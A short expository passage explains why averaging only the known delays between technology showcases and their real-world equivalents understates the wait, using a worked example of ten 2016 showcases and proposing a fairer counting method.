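Averaging the known delays would add another error, because it leaves out showcases that still have no real equivalent. Suppose that of ten showcases from 2016, six had a real equivalent after an average of two years and four still have none. The average known delay is two years, but someone who saw one of the ten in 2016 and expected a real equivalent by 2026 would have been wrong four times in ten. A fair test would list showcases when they first appear, define in writing what would count as a real equivalent, and include those that still have none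 in the total.
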